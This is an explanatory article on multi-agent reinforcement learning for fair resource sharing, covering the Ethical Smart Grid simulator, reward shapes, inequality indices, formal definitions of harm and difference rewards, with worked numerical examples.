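# Multi-agent reinforcement learning with moral constraints: how agents learn to meet their own needs without harming others

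## Learning agents that share a resource

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, or agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent tries actions, receives a numerical score for the result, and learns to favour actions that score well. Researchers in machine ethics, which studies how machines can behave ethically towards people and one another, use this method to study how agents share scarce goods such as food, water and energy. The designers want each agent to meet its own need without harming the others. Nearly all the evidence so far comes from simulation.

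Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed work published before January 2024 and found that the equitable sharing of resources was the only family of test cases to see much use. They also found that teams rarely used one another's settings and mostly compared their ethical agents with agents that had no ethics. Results from different teams are therefore hard to compare.

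### A neighbourhood that shares its power

The Ethical Smart Grid simulates one such setting. Its documentation, *The SmartGrid use-case*, published by the ETHICS.AI research project under the name ethicsai, describes a small neighbourhood with a local source of energy, such as a hydroelectric plant. Each agent represents a building and makes decisions on behalf of the people in it. Every building has a small battery, which its own solar panel or similar source slowly charges, and a connection to the national grid, which the simulator treats as unlimited.

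There are three kinds of building. *Positioning, abstract overview and illustrative domain*, a thesis chapter from the same project, gives their sizes. The numbers of buildings come from the two versions of the neighbourhood that Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023) used in their experiments in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours*.

| Building | Largest single transfer | Battery | Number in the small version | Number in the medium version |
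|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 2,500 Wh | 500 Wh | 20 | 80 |
| Office | 14,100 Wh | 2,500 Wh | 5 | 19 |
| School | 205,000 Wh | 10,000 Wh | 1 | 1 |

In the small version, the school can draw more energy in an hour than the other 25 buildings combined (205,000 Wh against 120,500 Wh), but the simulator counts it as only one of 26 agents when measuring equality.

In each action, the agent sets six quantities of energy: how much to consume from the local plant, consume from its battery, store from the plant, give back to the plant from its battery, buy from the national grid and sell to the grid. It can do all six in the same hour.

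Before acting, the agent receives eleven observations, several of which involve comfort, a score from 0 to 1 for how well an agent's need is met. Eight observations are the same for every agent: the hour, the energy available from the plant, how equal comfort is between agents, the share of energy wasted, how far the neighbourhood avoided using the national grid, the median comfort, the proportion of agents with comfort below half the median, and how much the agents overdrew the local supply. The other three are private: the charge in the agent's battery, its own comfort, and its gains and losses from trading. This split protects privacy, but it means an agent can learn only that some of its neighbours are doing badly, not which ones.

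The buildings' hourly needs come from the figures for Anchorage, Alaska, in Ong and Clark's (2014) *Commercial and Residential Hourly Load Profiles for all TMY3 Locations*. Chaput and colleagues describe these as real consumption profiles, but according to the US government's catalogue entry for *Commercial and Residential Hourly Load Profiles*, they are the output of building models run on typical weather, not meter readings. The entry lists several errors, including heating dates that suit one city but are applied to a whole climate zone, and directs users to a newer, validated dataset. These problems matter little when comparing learning methods, since every method faces the same needs, but they would matter a good deal to anyone using a result as a forecast for an actual street.

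How much the agents compete depends on the supply. In one setting, ethicsai's *smartgrid.util.available_energy.RandomEnergyGenerator*, the local plant produces between 80% and 120% of what the agents need. In another, ethicsai's *smartgrid.util.available_energy.ScarceEnergyGenerator*, it produces 60% to 80%, so it can never satisfy everyone. The conflict is softened by the assumption that when the agents together take more than the plant has produced, the neighbourhood automatically draws the difference from the national grid. Taken literally, this means that one building's excess use brings in outside energy and does not directly leave the house next door cold. The plant's output also does not depend on past use, so overuse at noon does not reduce the supply at one o'clock.

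The current version of the simulator follows PettingZoo, a common programming interface for multi-agent environments. According to ethicsai's *Usage* page, other teams can attach their own learning methods with little change, which may help with the lack of shared test cases.

### Policies, rewards and games

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, for instance how much to store at three in the morning when the battery is half empty. After each action the agent receives a reward. The reward does not reveal which action would have been best. It only grades the one taken, so the agent has to find better ones by trying them. What the agent learns to maximise is the discounted sum of its rewards over time,

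r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the future counts. At γ = 0.9, the value in one of Chaput and colleagues' algorithms, a reward ten hours away counts for about 35% of the same reward now. Discounting matters most where a resource can run out, because an agent that hardly counts the future has little reason to leave anything for it.

A Markov game is the standard model of several such agents in one environment. At each step, all the agents act at once. The environment's current state and the agents' joint action determine the probability of each next state and the reward each agent receives. A household's reward can therefore fall because of something the school did. The agents usually see only part of the state, as with the eleven observations in the smart grid.

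Game theorists describe where such a game may settle with the notion of a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Write Vᵢ for the discounted sum that agent i can expect, πᵢ for its policy and π₋ᵢ for the policies of all the others. The policies form a Nash equilibrium if

Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

for every agent i and every alternative policy π′ᵢ. A dominant policy meets a stronger condition: it is best for the agent whatever the others do. Neither condition implies that the outcome is good for the group.

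Suppose ten boats fish one bay. An extra crate of fish is worth 1 to the boat that lands it but reduces the value of the fleet's future catches by 3, or 0.3 for each boat. Landing the crate leaves a boat 0.7 better off whatever the other nine do, so taking it is the dominant strategy. But if all ten boats take a crate, each gains 1 and loses 3, ending up 2 worse off than if all had held back. This is a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by taking more but all lose if all do so. A crew that recognizes this cannot avoid the loss by holding back alone, since it would give up its own crate and still lose 2.7 in future catches because of the other nine.

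### What purely self-interested learners did

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, built a dilemma of this kind at DeepMind and let agents learn in it with no moral term in any agent's reward. Their learning algorithm is now old, but the experiment is still useful for showing how agents behave when they learn from self-interest alone.

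The agents moved around a two-dimensional map and collected apples. The chance that an apple grew back depended on how many apples remained within two squares of the spot: zero with none, 1% per step with one or two, 5% with three or four, and 10% with more than four. If the agents stripped a patch bare, it stayed bare until the 1,000-step episode ended. The agents could also fire a "time-out beam" that removed any agent it hit from the game for 25 steps. Firing brought no reward and being hit brought no penalty, but the shooter lost time and the target lost the chance to collect apples.

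An agent alone on a small map learned restraint and came close to the best possible harvesting pattern, because it could collect later whatever it left unharvested.

Groups behaved quite differently. For roughly the first 900 episodes the agents were clumsy, apples stayed plentiful, and the total harvest was close to the highest it would ever be. As the agents became better at harvesting, the stock collapsed. About 500 steps into an episode nothing was left to regrow, and at the low point the agents collected less than half of what they had collected when they moved at random. From around episode 1,500 the harvest recovered, and it eventually rose slightly above its starting level. The agents had learned to shoot one another rather than to hold back, at first only when apples were very scarce and later when they were more plentiful. This kept part of the group out of play at any moment, which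 gave the field time to regrow. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, harvesting was much less sustainable.

Perolat and colleagues suggest that trial-and-error learning may sometimes be enough to manage a commons. This seems a generous description of a recovery that depended on removing competitors, and they put the word "solved" in quotation marks.

Exclusion was clearest in a variant where only one of the twelve agents could fire. That agent took over a territory and kept the others out. It harvested sustainably there, for the same reason as in the solitary case, while the other eleven generally depleted the rest of the map. In another variant, all the agents could fire, but walls divided the map into regions. Where each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard one could take the largest share of the apples for a long time. On a map where one region was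 also more fertile than the rest, the other agents never caught up. The early learner had no such advantage when there were more entrances or no walls.

Perolat and colleagues also estimated the payoffs of firing and not firing by mixing agents of both types in different proportions. The beam had eased the dilemma over apples, but its use created a new one. Late in training, firing was dominant, so the Nash equilibrium was for everyone to fire, even though the average return was highest when seven of the players did not fire.

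Agents seem to need a change in their rewards to show restraint without being forced. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) gave agents altruistic preferences by sharing rewards between them in Harvest, another game about a limited public resource. When these preferences were strong enough, the agents used the resource sustainably. The method slows learning when agents barely affect one another, because the others' rewards then act as noise.

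### Two measures of inequality

Perolat and colleagues measured equality as one minus the Gini index of the agents' returns. The smart grid uses the Hoover index of its agents' comforts. Both indices are 0 when all agents have the same amount.

The Gini index adds up the differences between all pairs of agents. For N agents with amounts x₁ to x_N,

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ xᵢ)

If three buildings have comforts of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the pairs differ by 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6. The formula counts each pair twice, so the differences add up to 2.4. The total comfort is 1.8, so the denominator is 2 × 3 × 1.8 = 10.8, and G is about 0.22.

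The Hoover index adds up each agent's distance from the mean, x̄:

H = Σᵢ |xᵢ − x̄| / (2 Σᵢ xᵢ)

In the same neighbourhood, the mean is 0.6 and the distances from it are 0.3, 0 and 0.3, so H is 0.6 / 3.6, or about 0.17. H is the share of the total that would have to be transferred to make everyone equal, here 0.3 out of 1.8.

The choice between the Gini and Hoover indices matters. Suppose the middle building gives up 0.15 of its comfort to the worst-off one, so that the comforts become 0.9, 0.45 and 0.45. The Gini index falls from 0.22 to 0.17, but the Hoover index does not change, because the giver moves as far from the mean as the receiver moves towards it. Agents in the smart grid would see no change in the equality figure, even though the worst-off building's comfort has risen by 50%.

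Both indices also have a narrower range in small groups. If one agent out of N holds everything, each index reaches 1 − 1/N, which is only 0.67 for three agents. Neither index measures how high the values are, so three buildings at 0.1 score as perfectly equal, just as three buildings at 0.9 do.

### Not harming, sharing fairly and helping

The Gini index bears on fairness, which concerns how the agents' shares compare, so a low value does not show that the agents have treated one another well. Avoiding harm is a separate requirement, under which an agent should not leave others worse off than they would otherwise have been. Whether it has done so depends on the situation chosen for comparison (the harm baseline). Beneficence requires an agent to help those in need, even if it did not cause the need.

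Within a single hour, an action can meet one of these demands and fail another. Suppose three households each have a comfort of 0.4, and an office's battery holds enough spare energy to raise one of them to 0.8. If the office supplies that energy, it helps one household and harms none, but the Gini index among the households rises from 0 to 0.17. If it sells the energy to the national grid, the households stay equal and no worse off, but the office fails to meet a need it could have met. Harm alone can also produce equality, as when a school crowds out the one comfortable household until it is as cold as its neighbours.

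Agents in the apple field can harm each other in two ways. An agent that fires the beam takes apples from a particular victim, even if the group's total harvest rises. An agent that strips a patch does a little harm to everyone, with no particular victim, and it is much less obvious what to compare the outcome with.

The smart grid's documentation lists four moral values: security of supply (improving one's own comfort), affordability, inclusiveness and environmental sustainability. Inclusiveness means making agents' comfort more equal, so it is a fairness value. None of the four is a general rule against harm or a duty to help, although an agent pursuing equality may end up avoiding harm or helping others. An agent also can't direct help to a needy neighbour, because it can give energy only to the common supply, which any neighbour may use.

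Designers first describe what each agent needs and turn the moral values into a training signal. In the smart grid, they often do this by comparing the group's result with what it would have been without the agent. They then decide how to combine the moral signal with the agent's reward for serving itself, and train the agents together, since the best policy for each depends on what the others do. After training, they measure who gained, who lost and whose needs remain unmet. Finally, they test the agents among others that do not share their values because, as Chaput and colleagues explain, even an agent certain to take moral values into account will have to work with others that may not consider ethics at all.

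## Describing what each agent needs

Before adding any moral term, a designer has to choose each agent's individual reward, the training signal for serving its own need. That choice largely determines how much the agents will conflict. Suppose two households each need 10 units of energy and the local plant produces 24. If each household's agent earns a point for every unit it takes, each does best by taking all 24, so they conflict. If the agents earn nothing for units beyond the first 10, both can meet their needs with 4 units left over.

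An agent whose need can be satisfied has no reason to take more than it needs, but agents still have a reason to conflict when there isn't enough for everyone. If the plant produces 16 units and each household has 8, either agent gains by taking 2 more from the other.

### Four shapes of reward

The table shows what one more unit is worth to an agent with a need of 10, depending on how much it already has. The four rewards use different scales, so values can be compared only within a row.

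| Reward | From 4 to 5 units | From 9 to 10 units | From 14 to 15 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Survival threshold at 10 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Comfort curve (illustrative) | +0.23 | +0.01 | under +0.0001 |
| Homeostatic (squared distance) | +11 | +1 | −9 |

A linear reward increases by the same amount with each unit an agent gains, however many it already has. Chaput and colleagues warn that rewarding agents only for their own contribution encourages greed. In their example, an agent tasked with taking waste to the bin could learn to steal waste from the others.

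Even with a linear reward, the solitary agent in Perolat and colleagues' apple field learned to spare a resource that regrows, but other agents may not. Pihlakas (2024), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, built a set of small tests on a grid. In one of them, food regrows more slowly as less of it remains. An agent that moved at random scored 9.04 on this test, compared with 5.88 for the best trained agent. Pihlakas explains that the random agent takes a while to find the food, so the food has time to spread across the map.

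A survival threshold rewards an agent only for reaching a minimum, as in the Ethical Gathering Game, where agents need a certain amount of food to survive. Below the threshold, 4 units and 5 units earn the same reward, so an agent learning by trial and error can't tell that 5 is better. The threshold also changes the best way to split a shortage. With 16 units, an equal split leaves both households below the threshold, whereas a split of 10 and 6 lets one of them survive. The equal split is better under the squared distance, because the penalties total 4 + 4 = 8 rather than 0 + 16 = 16. The linear reward totals 16 for both splits.

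The Ethical Smart Grid uses a comfort curve. According to EthicsAI's *smartgrid.agents.profile.comfort.flexible_comfort_profile*, comfort depends on the ratio of consumption to need. The curves belong to the generalised logistic family, whose standard form is

comfort = A + (K − A) / (C + Q·e^(−B(x − M)))^(1/ν)

In this formula, x is the ratio of consumption to need, B sets how steeply the curve rises, and M shifts it sideways. A and K set the lower and upper levels, and C, Q and ν adjust the shape. The table uses the simplest version, 1 / (1 + e^(−B(x − M))), with B = 10 and M = 0.5. These values are illustrative and don't come from the simulator.

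EthicsAI chose this family because it caps comfort at 1 even when a building consumes more than it needs. *Positioning, abstract overview and illustrative domain* argues that an agent should probably not consume more than it needs even when energy is plentiful, so that others can consume too. Excess consumption neither raises nor lowers comfort, so another part of the reward has to discourage it.

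Users can also differ in how easily they are satisfied. EthicsAI's *Source code for smartgrid.agents.profile.comfort* contains flexible, neutral and strict versions of the comfort curve. The flexible curve rises quickly, so a building reaches a high comfort with only part of its need. Designers set the need and the comfort curve separately for each type of building, so two buildings with the same need can have different curves. If both receive 60% of their need, the one with the stricter curve will usually have lower comfort, and a rule that equalises comfort will send it more energy. That seems right for a clinic, but less so for an office whose occupants prefer to be warm.

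With an S-shaped curve, maximising total comfort can also lead to very unequal outcomes when the shortage is severe. On the illustrative curve, two households that split 8 units equally have a comfort of 0.27 each, or 0.54 in total. If one household takes all 8 and the other gets nothing, the total is 0.96.

A homeostatic reward pays for moving closer to a set point and charges for moving away from it, much as a body regulates its temperature. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, define the reward as the fall in a quantity called drive:

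rₜ = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁), where D(H) = (Σᵢ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

H is the list of the agent's internal levels hᵢ, such as food and water, and h*ᵢ is the set point for each. Dulberg and colleagues used n = 4 and m = 2, which for a single need gives the squared distance from the set point, (x − 10)² in the example. Going from 4 to 5 units reduces the drive from 36 to 25, for a reward of 11. Going from 14 to 15 raises it from 16 to 25, for a reward of −9, whereas the linear reward is 1 in both cases.

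When an agent has several needs, this formula gives the most reward for reducing the largest shortage. An agent that is 6 units short of food and 1 unit short of water gets a reward of about 11 for a unit of food but only about 0.01 for a unit of water. It also can't increase its total reward by starving itself and then eating, because the reward it loses while starving cancels the reward it gains by eating.

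### Learning to stop at enough

An agent whose reward has a set point may not learn to stay near it. Pihlakas trained agents with DQN, a deep learning method that estimates the long-term value of each action. When more food was always better, the agents scored about 19.9, almost the same as an agent following hand-written rules. When both too little and too much food were penalised, the hand-written rules scored 8.20, but the DQN agents scored between −90.7 and −91.6, no better than moving at random (−90.75). The map layout changed between episodes in these tests. On a single fixed map, the best DQN agent scored −72.9, which is still very poor.

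Dulberg and colleagues had more success with the same method. Their single agent had four needs and reliably reached its set points within 30,000 steps. The tasks differ in several ways that might explain this. In their grid, resources thin out smoothly with distance, so the agent can tell which way to go from the squares around it. The agent is also rewarded whenever a level moves towards its set point, whereas Pihlakas applies a penalty whenever a level lies outside its range. Finally, Dulberg and colleagues measured performance in the environment where the agent learned.

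When Dulberg and colleagues froze one of the four need levels at an unfamiliar value halfway through the experiment, an agent with a single network lost control of the other three. An agent with a separate network for each need kept them stable.

### Diminishing reward shaping

An older method makes an agent's appetite fall with its recent success instead of tying it to a need. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Designing Non-greedy Reinforcement Learning Agents with Diminishing Reward Shaping*, wanted to stop strong agents from starving weak ones without requiring any agent to know what the others had received. They multiplied each reward by a factor that depends on I, the agent's total reward over the last W rounds:

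R′ = R × F(I)

In the simplest version, F is 1 while I is at or below a limit τ, and 0 above it. With τ = 2 and W = 5, an agent that has collected three apples in the last five rounds earns nothing for a fourth until an earlier apple drops out of the window. Other versions reduce the reward gradually or turn it into a penalty. The rule is the same for every agent, but it mostly affects the strong ones, since weak agents seldom collect enough to exceed the limit.

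Sun and colleagues tested the method in an apple-gathering game on a 5 × 5 grid and in a game where hunters chase a single prey. In the two-player games, the strong agent could move two squares per round and the weak agent only one. They measured equality by the entropy of the agents' shares, which is 1 for an even split between two agents and about 0.47 for a 90%–10% split. With the shaping, the weak agent obtained significantly more, and entropy rose. Results were similar with three agents. The total harvest tended to fall, because new apples and prey appeared only after an agent had taken the old ones.

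The shaping made the strong agent dominate less when apples grew back quickly, but barely changed its behaviour when they were scarce. Sun and colleagues regard this as desirable because they wanted stronger agents to keep a better chance of obtaining resources. From the standpoint of need, it is a serious weakness, since the weak agent loses its protection when it most needs it. The method also doesn't measure need, so a school and a household with the same τ would lose interest after consuming the same amount of energy.

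### When one agent's state depends on another's

An agent that stops taking food once it has enough may leave some for others, but it still has no reason to feed them. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) asked whether seeing that a partner is hungry is enough to make an agent feed it, or whether the partner's hunger has to affect the agent's own reward.

The simplest environment has two agents, each with high or low energy. At every step, an agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low, where it stays until it gets food. Only one agent, the Possessor, can act. It either eats, which sets its own energy to high, or passes the food to the other agent, the Partner, which sets the Partner's energy to high. The episode ends if either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row. An agent concerned only with its own energy does best by always eating,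 because passing the food risks leaving it hungry.

Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor. One knew and cared only about its own state. Another could observe the Partner's state, which they call cognitive empathy. A third could not observe it, but its drive rose when the Partner's did (affective empathy):

D = D_possessor + 0.5 × D_partner

The fourth Possessor could observe its Partner and also had its drive coupled to the Partner's. Only the two versions with coupled drives learned to help. The Possessor that could only observe its hungry Partner let it starve, much like the one with neither feature. The Possessor with only a coupled drive passed food often and indiscriminately, while the one with both features learned to pass it more selectively, when the Partner's energy was low.

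Low energy adds about 2.94 to an agent's drive. If the Possessor's energy is high and the Partner's is low, passing cuts the combined drive by half of that, 1.47. Passing also carries a 10% risk of a 2.94 increase, but that averages only 0.29, so the coupling still gives the Possessor a reason to pass. If both have low energy, eating cuts the combined drive by 2.94 and passing by only 1.47, so the Possessor's own need comes first.

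The same pattern appeared in two harder environments. In one, the Possessor had to carry food along a row of five squares. In the other, both agents moved freely around a field, and an agent that ran too low or had an accident could not move until the other fed it. A coupled agent would fetch food for its stranded partner.

In a further experiment, the Possessor had to infer the Partner's energy from an outward "expression", five numbers generated from the Partner's internal state. It learned to read these expressions by studying its own. On the row of squares, the pair survived about 350 steps when the Possessor only inferred the Partner's state, about 2,150 when its drive was coupled to that inferred state, and 2,600 to 2,800 when it had both.

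The observing Possessor probably did not help because of its homeostatic reward, even though the Partner's starvation ended the episode for both. An agent resting at its set point earns roughly zero per step, so it loses almost nothing when the episode ends. An agent with a linear reward would lose all its future meals and might feed its partner out of self-interest. The finding that seeing a partner's need is not enough to make an agent help may therefore not hold for other rewards.

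Coupling does not always make sharing easy to learn either. In Pihlakas's food-sharing test, two agents share one food tile, only one can eat at a time, and each scores points when the other eats. On changing maps, the best of the DQN agents and other conventional reinforcement learners scored −81.8, barely above the random agent's −87.5. The language model GPT-4o-mini scored 11.4 in a single run, still well below the hand-written rules' 41.5.

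### Overstated needs

If an agent responds to its neighbours' needs, the neighbours may gain by appearing needier than they are. Yoshida and Man's agents cannot do this, because a fixed function generates their expressions. Buildings in the smart grid cannot either, because the simulator takes each need from a table of consumption figures, not from users' own reports. Neither experiment shows what would happen if users could exaggerate.

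Suppose two households each need 10 units of energy, the plant produces 16, and an allocator divides the energy in proportion to what they request. If both request what they need, each gets 8. If one requests 16.7, it gets 10 and the other gets 6. If the penalty is the squared distance between what a household needs and what it gets, the exaggerator's penalty falls from 4 to 0 while its neighbour's rises from 4 to 16. If both exaggerate equally, each gets 8 again, and the allocator can no longer tell from the requests how much each one needs.

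When energy is scarce, the exaggeration is hard to detect from consumption because the household uses everything it receives. It becomes visible when energy is plentiful, because the household then receives 16.7 units, 6.7 more than it needs. A careful exaggerator would ask for less when energy is plentiful, so requests that grow as supply shrinks are another warning sign. They are not proof, since a cold spell can raise real needs and reduce supply at the same time.

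An allocator can estimate needs from past consumption instead of taking requests, as the smart grid does. But this rewards households that have always used a lot, and it underestimates the needs of those that keep the heating off because they cannot afford it. A cap on requests limits exaggeration but also hurts anyone whose real need exceeds the cap. A price discourages exaggeration too, but it deters poor households more than rich ones.

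How a limit is presented can also matter. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) found that AI agents sharing a resource changed their requests when they learned the numerical value of a cap, even though the cap was the same.

A "karma" economy is designed to discourage exaggeration without using money. Users spend points to claim a resource and earn points when they give way to others. They cannot buy points, so wealth gives them no advantage. A household that claims urgency today will have fewer points tomorrow, so it has a reason to save them for when it really needs energy. The scheme works best when people use it repeatedly and their needs rise and fall at different times. It helps much less when someone's need is always high. A patient with medical equipment at home, for example, would keep running out of points unless the designers granted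 extra ones, and the designers would then have to verify the patient's need another way.

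## Turning harm and other moral values into rewards

A moral reward is a training signal for respecting a moral value. To train an agent to avoid harming others, a designer needs a moral reward that falls when the agent does harm. The designer must decide what counts as harm, which depends on the harm baseline.

### Choosing a baseline

Suppose a store holds 10 units of food and three agents need 4 each. One possible baseline for harm is what the others would have had without the agent, so an agent does harm if it leaves them with less than that. Without the agent, the other two would take 4 each and leave 2, so the agent may take only 2. The same limit applies to all three agents. If they all obey it, they eat 6 units, leave 4 in the store and each go 2 units short.

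The waste grows as food becomes scarcer. With 12 units, each of the three agents may take its full 4. With 8, full meals for the other two would use up all the food, so no agent may take any and all 8 units stay in the store. The rule fails because each agent reserves a full meal for each of the other two.

If the baseline is an equal share, each agent may take 3.33 units. The agents then eat all the food and each falls 0.67 short. But this baseline contains a view about fairness, and it works badly when needs differ. If one agent needs 8 units and the other two need 1 each, 10 units are enough for everyone, but an equal-share rule would still limit the first agent to 3.33 and leave 4.67 units uneaten.

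A designer could also measure harm by comparing each agent's share with what it had earlier. This protects whichever agent took a resource first. In Perolat and colleagues' apple field, an agent that had seized a walled region would count as harmed as soon as the others got in.

### Two formal definitions of harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had taken a default action. In simplified form, the harm to someone is

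h = E[max(0, U_default − U_actual)]

where U is the person's utility and the expectation E covers uncertainty about what the default action would have led to. Gains count as zero, so they can't cancel losses. If an action is equally likely to leave a neighbour 2 units better off or 2 units worse off, its average effect is zero but its expected harm is 1.

Suppose agents A and B take 4 units each from the store and C gets the remaining 2. If the default action is to take nothing, C would have had 4 units without A's meal, so A did 2 units of harm. B also did 2 units, so the harms add up to 4, although C is only 2 units short. If the default is to take an equal share, A and B each did 0.67 units of harm, which add up to the 1.33 units C is short of its equal share.

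The weak point of this definition is the default action. Doing nothing may be a sensible default for a doctor choosing a treatment, but an agent that takes nothing from a food store starves.

Comparing outcomes with and without an action can also miss harm when someone else was about to do the same thing. Suppose A takes the last crate of food, which B would otherwise have taken. C goes hungry either way, so A's action seems to have made no difference to C. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) instead bases harm on causation, and allows some facts to be held fixed while others change. If we hold fixed the fact that B didn't take the crate, C would have eaten had A left it, so A's action caused C's hunger.

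On this account, an agent harms someone only if it causes them a worse outcome and their utility is below a default utility, a level chosen in advance. The default is meant to separate harming people from merely failing to benefit them, but the difficulty is then choosing the level. Suppose A and B take 4 units each and C gets 2. With a default of 2 units, nobody harmed C, and with a default of 3.33, both A and B did. With a default of 4, even under an equal split every agent counts as harming the others, because everyone is below 4 and each agent could have taken less.

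Richens and colleagues argue that in simple cases without uncertainty, this definition amounts to their own with two changes. It considers every action the agent could have taken, not just one default, and it ignores harm to anyone at or above the default utility. On this reading, an agent can harm a hungry neighbour by eating its own meal, since it could have gone without, which comes close to a duty to help. In this form, the definition also establishes only whether an agent caused harm, not how much. If a designer turned it directly into a penalty, an agent that took one unit too many would receive the same penalty as one that emptied the store.

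### Leaving others able to act

Another approach rewards an agent for what others can still achieve after it acts. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) adds an estimate of the others' future returns to the agent's own reward. An agent that borrows a shared tool then has a reason to put it back, even without a rule about tools.

The agent needs some idea of what the others want. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) has the agent project its own rewards onto them. The agent doesn't need to know how the others learn, or even whether they are machines, but the method assumes that they value the same things it does. In the smart grid, a household's agent that projected its own needs onto the school would badly underestimate how much energy the school needs.

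This approach also depends on the baseline. If the agent loses reward whenever the others can achieve less than they could at the start, and each of them could have taken 4 units from the store, the agent may again take only 2.

### Difference rewards

Many moral rewards score the whole group instead of identifying individual victims. The simplest version gives every agent the group's score. But as Chaput and colleagues explain, an agent that behaves badly still gets a good reward when the others behave well, and its behavior lowers their rewards. The agents can't tell from the reward which of them should change.

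A difference reward deals with this by comparing the group's score with the score it would have had if the agent had not acted:

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

G is the group's score, z is the situation together with everyone's actions, and z₋ᵢ is the same without agent i's action. If a group harvests 30 apples but would have harvested 27 without one of its members, that agent's difference reward is 3. If another agent picks 5 apples but obstructs the others so that they pick 8 fewer, its reward is −3.

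The second term does not depend on what the agent does, so any action that raises the group's score by 1 also raises the agent's reward by 1. The agent therefore has the same goal as the group, but much of the variation caused by other agents' behaviour cancels out. Calculating this reward requires working out what would have happened without the agent. A simulator can often do this, but nobody can repeat the same afternoon on a real street without one of the houses.

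Like the first harm rule, a difference reward uses the agent's absence as its baseline, but it measures the change in the group's total, G. If G is the amount of food eaten, an agent that causes one neighbour to lose 3 units and another to gain 4 gets a reward of 1, because the second neighbour's gain offsets the first one's loss.

### The smart grid's equity reward

Chaput and colleagues applied this idea to equality of comfort. They measure equity as 1 minus the Hoover index, and each agent's reward is the equity of all the comforts minus the equity of the same list with the agent's comfort left out:

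R_eq = (1 − Hoover(all comforts)) − (1 − Hoover(all comforts except the agent's))

For three buildings with comforts of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the rewards are:

| Building | Comfort | Equity with all three | Equity without this building | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.94 | −0.11 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.81 | +0.03 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.86 | −0.02 |

C gets a penalty even though it is the worst-off building and has harmed no one, and B earns a reward for being in the middle. An equity reward therefore differs from one based on harm, even though it punishes A the most.

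The penalty pushes C in a sensible direction. If C raises its comfort to 0.5, its reward rises slightly above zero. But A can also improve its reward, from −0.11 to −0.01, by cutting its own comfort to 0.6, even if no other agent receives the energy it gives up.

The formula also leaves B's and C's comforts unchanged when it removes A. That is reasonable in the smart grid, where the national grid covers any overuse. In a setting where energy runs out, the formula would not account for A's effect on the others' comforts. For example, if A's consumption lowers both neighbours from 0.9 to 0.4 and A also ends up at 0.4, the comforts are equal whether or not A is included, so A's reward is 0.

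When Chaput and colleagues trained agents on this reward alone, equity averaged 1.00 with QSOM, one of two learning algorithms they introduced. The average was the same in both sizes of neighbourhood, whether the buildings' needs followed an average day or a full year. MADDPG, an established method, reached only 0.53 to 0.56. A score of 1.00 means that the buildings were equally comfortable, which could be true even if all of them were cold.

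### The over-consumption reward

A second reward in the smart grid discourages agents from taking more than the local plant supplies. Chaput and colleagues describe it as a comparison between the current overuse and the overuse there would have been without the agent. The formula they print does not match that description:

R_oc = 1 − OC / T − (OC − tᵢ) / (T − tᵢ)

OC is the energy the agents took beyond the supply, T is the total they took and tᵢ is what agent i took, counting both consumption and storage. A difference reward would subtract the score without the agent from the score with it. If the score is 1 minus the share of overuse, this gives

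R = (1 − OC / T) − (1 − (OC − tᵢ) / (T − tᵢ)) = (OC − tᵢ) / (T − tᵢ) − OC / T

The sign of the term without the agent is reversed, and the two 1s cancel. Suppose the plant supplies 10 units and three agents take 6, 4 and 2, exceeding the supply by 2.

| Units taken | Reward as printed | Reward as described |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.50 | −0.83 |
| 4 | 1.08 | −0.42 |
| 2 | 0.83 | −0.17 |

The printed formula gives the highest reward to the agent that took the most, but this may be only a misprint. Chaput and colleagues remark that an agent can satisfy the reward by consuming nothing, which fits their description better than it fits the formula. If the other two agents take 6 of the 10 units, the formula gives the third agent 1 for taking nothing and 1.67 for taking the remaining 4. The published scores can't show whether the formula is a misprint, because they average a measure for the whole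 neighbourhood rather than the agents' individual rewards.

Even in this form, the reward depends on how much an agent takes, not how much it needs, so a school that heats its classrooms gets a larger penalty than a household that heats an empty room. The reward also doesn't depend on whether anyone was left with too little as a result.

### Penalties for forbidden acts, rewards for good ones

Rewards based on equity or over-consumption depend on outcomes. *A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) argues that this leaves out part of morality. Actions can matter as much as their outcomes, and a society may expect its members to respect a value even when doing so is not best for them. Social dilemmas capture neither point because they are defined entirely by what the agents gain and lose.

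Their example is the public civility game. Two agents walk to their destinations across a small grid, and a piece of garbage may block the way. An agent can push it aside at once and risk hitting the other agent, wait to push it until nobody is near, or take it to a wastebasket. Each agent's individual reward favours arriving quickly and includes a penalty for being hit.

If both agents use the wastebasket, each can expect a return of 5.30. If both push the garbage away regardless, each can expect 5.45. If only one does, it can expect 6.38 and the other 4.37. Pushing is therefore the dominant policy, and both agents do slightly better when they both push than when they both use the wastebasket, so this is not a social dilemma by the usual definition. Yet when agents trained on their individual rewards alone, someone got hurt in 63% of episodes.

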